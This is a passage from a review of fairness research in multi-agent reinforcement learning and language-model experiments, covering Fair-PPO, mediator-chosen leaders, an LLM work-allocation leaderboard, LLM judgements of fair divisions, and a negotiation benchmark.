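| Fair-PPO, *a* = 0.25, *b* = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 | 3.94 |
| Fair-PPO, *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 | 4.07 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 | 4.51 |

The milder version of Fair-PPO narrowed the gap by 3% with almost no reduction in patients treated. The stronger version narrowed it by 22% but treated 35% fewer patients. However, in another comparison in the same paper, ordinary PPO treated only 63.9 patients a day, so part of the 35% reduction may be variation between training runs.

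It is also unclear whether the impaired patients benefited. Under the stronger version, they waited slightly longer for an escort than under ordinary PPO. A gap between two groups can narrow because the worse-off group gains or because the better-off group loses, and either change reduces the penalty equally.

Proportional fairness doesn't have this problem, because its objective rises whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. In the radio game, a rule based only on the gap between payoffs would rate silence, (0, 0), the same as (4, 4). Fair-PPO also rewards the agents for treating patients, but a large enough penalty can outweigh that reward. This difference helps explain why fairness raised the total in CleanUp and lowered it in the hospital. In CleanUp, the fair objective gave agents that had been contributing little a reason to harvest.

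La Malfa and colleagues calculate the 35% relative to what ordinary PPO achieves, so it is not a price of fairness in the earlier sense, which compares a fair outcome with the largest possible total. SOTO treated 240 patients a day, so the maximum is at least that high, and ordinary PPO fell at least 56% short of it.

Their other test was a berry-growing game in which half the agents could move only every second turn. Policies with a smaller gap between fast and slow agents generally earned less than ordinary PPO, and their agents spent more time ripening berries that others could eat. Another earlier method, FEN, had the smallest gap, but its agents ate berries until the supply ran out. They had the lowest average reward and the most inequality between individuals. The fast and slow groups were nearly equal on average mainly because both groups earned little.

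### Choosing who moves first

These methods all change what the agents maximise. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agents selfish and change the order of play. In each round, a mediator, which is a separate learning agent, chooses one agent to move first, and the others respond. In their experiments, the mediator aims to maximise the lowest return any agent gets over the whole game.

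In the battle of the sexes with payoffs of (2, 1) and (1, 2), whoever moves first chooses their favourite activity and the other goes along. A permanent leader gets 2 per round and the follower gets 1. If the players take turns moving first, each averages 1.5.

A fixed rota would achieve that without a mediator, but it can fail in games where leaders must give something up to be fair. The leader in the last round gains no future favour by being generous. Knowing this, the leader in the round before has no reason to be generous either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The mediator takes account of what each agent has earned so far, and it can let an agent that led fairly lead again. In the experiments, this produced fairer returns than the alternatives tested.

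The method depends on the lead being valuable. In the version of the radio game where a collision destroys both signals, the second player stays quiet once the first starts transmitting, so a mediator could achieve payoffs of (4, 4) by giving player 1 the lead in a third of the slots. In the original game, the second player transmits anyway, so the lead is worth nothing in any single slot and the mediator has much less influence over the payoffs.

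### Language models that hand out work

A language model that allocates resources among others has no payoff of its own at stake. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 models in this position. Each model distributed questions among 12 recipients, all smaller language models of varying ability. The researchers treated each question as a benefit to its recipient, as a job would be for a person. They ran 63 simulations of 50 questions each, grouped so that the same recipients tended to do well throughout.

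Efficiency was the return on investment, which is the number of correct answers divided by their cost. Longer answers cost more. Fairness was one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of questions each recipient received. A model's score was its fairness multiplied by its efficiency. The table shows six of the models and three simple rules. Its figures are averages over the simulations, so the score is not exactly the product of the two columns before it.

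| Allocator | Fairness | Return on investment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 0.64 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.53 | 59.4 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.45 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
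| Rule: choose from the best performers so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Among the first five models, from Kimi-K2 down to Hunyuan-TurboS, efficiency rises as fairness falls. Each of the other 15 models, including GPT-5, did worse on both measures than at least one of these five, so its allocations were more unequal than they needed to be for the efficiency it achieved.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation. The models' allocations were unequal, but a good utilitarian would have been much more efficient. Choosing from the best performers gave a return of 122, while no model got above 70. This seems to be partly because some models, including GPT-5, relied too heavily on the ability ratings they received at the start and too little on results. Inequality can come from mistaken beliefs about who is productive as well as from a preference for productivity.

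Two of the simple rules outscored every model, and choosing at random outscored 15 of the 20 models. The comparison may be a little unfair, because the models could see only the last three rounds, while the two better rules used running totals for each recipient. The ranking also depends on how the score combines the two measures. If the score used the square root of fairness, choosing from the best performers would beat choosing whoever had received the fewest questions by about 61 to 38.

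Small changes to the prompt shifted the balance between fairness and efficiency. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning lowered its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45 and raised its efficiency. Across ten models, threatening penalties for inequality raised fairness by an average of 0.08 and lowered the return on investment by an average of 6.3. Claude Sonnet 4 reacted much more strongly, gaining 0.23 in fairness and losing 17.9 in efficiency. A model's position in the table is therefore a poor guide to how it would allocate work under a different prompt. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

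The experiment shows how models divide things among others who cannot refuse work, bargain or threaten to leave. The models therefore had no disagreement point to take into account.

### What people and models call fair

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put models in the position of a recipient. They used an existing set of answers from 150 people and asked models the same questions. Each person had judged ten ways of dividing treasure among four pirates, where the treasure was ten items that could not be split.

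In one example, you value a treasure at $236 and your share of it, a trophy and a jacket, at $73. An equal share would be worth $59, so the division is proportional from your point of view. But another pirate has the diamond, the radio and the silver brick, which you value at $74. You would rather have that share, so the division is not envy-free. It meets a weaker standard, because your envy would disappear if the other pirate gave up any one of those items.

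People and models ranked these standards similarly and judged envy-free divisions fair most often. The models were stricter than people about the other standards. The next table shows acceptance rates for shares that were proportional or met one of two weaker guarantees.

| Judge | Saw only their own share | Saw everyone's share |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 77% | 73% |
| Phi-4 | 36% | 69% |
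| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33% | 19% |

The most capable models often rejected a proportional share after seeing that someone else had a better one. More capable models did not match people's answers more closely overall. The small model Phi-4 matched individual answers 67% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Agreement was highest for very small and very large shares, where people also agree with one another.

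The researchers also asked some participants whether they would swap shares with another pirate. When a swap would benefit both pirates, people chose it less than half the time, but every model chose it more than 80% of the time. Many of the people made swaps that helped the other pirate at their own expense, which most models never did. On this evidence, the models are better than people at finding Pareto improvements and less willing to make sacrifices.

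The wording of the question affected which standard the models used. Han and colleagues had another language model classify the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models mostly compared it with an equal share or with the other pirates' shares. When asked whether to swap, they mostly reasoned about their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. Someone building a negotiating system could therefore choose a standard of fairness by accident, by how they phrase the question.

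Han and colleagues warn that a strict model might reject agreements that the people it represents would have accepted. The worry is reasonable, but their experiment doesn't test it, because calling a share unacceptable had no effect on the models' payoffs. In a negotiation, a refusal leads to the disagreement point. Player 2 in the radio game could call (3.5, 4.25) unfair and still accept it, because the alternative is a payoff of 3. To learn whether strict judgements lead to failed agreements, we would have to let the models bargain and give them their disagreement payoffs when they refuse.

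### Comparing agreements with no agreement

Most of these experiments compare one way of training or instructing agents with another. They therefore show whether an outcome is more equal or has a larger total payoff, but usually not whether each participant does better than at an equilibrium among selfish players. In CleanUp, for example, a cleaner who gets no apples has lost by cooperating if selfish agents would still harvest some, but may be no worse off if selfish agents would let the river fill up and the apples die out.

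*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to making this comparison. In its games, self-interested players meet in pairs and make binding commitments, each of which affects what later pairs can agree. Some games are computer-generated, and others are based on position papers from a climate negotiation exercise. The paper compares every result with a "No Negotiation" baseline, in which players exchange no offers and each chooses their commitments alone.

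Benac and colleagues then add up the players' gains over this baseline. No negotiating method they tested was best in every type of game. The total does not show who gained, however. The baseline total is the same whatever the players agree, so subtracting it never changes which agreement scores highest. In the radio game, (12, 0) would still score highest, even though it leaves player 2 worse off than at the equilibrium. Reporting the smallest individual gain next to the total would show when a player is left worse off. This would need no new experiments, because the researchers already calculate every player's payoff with and without negotiation.
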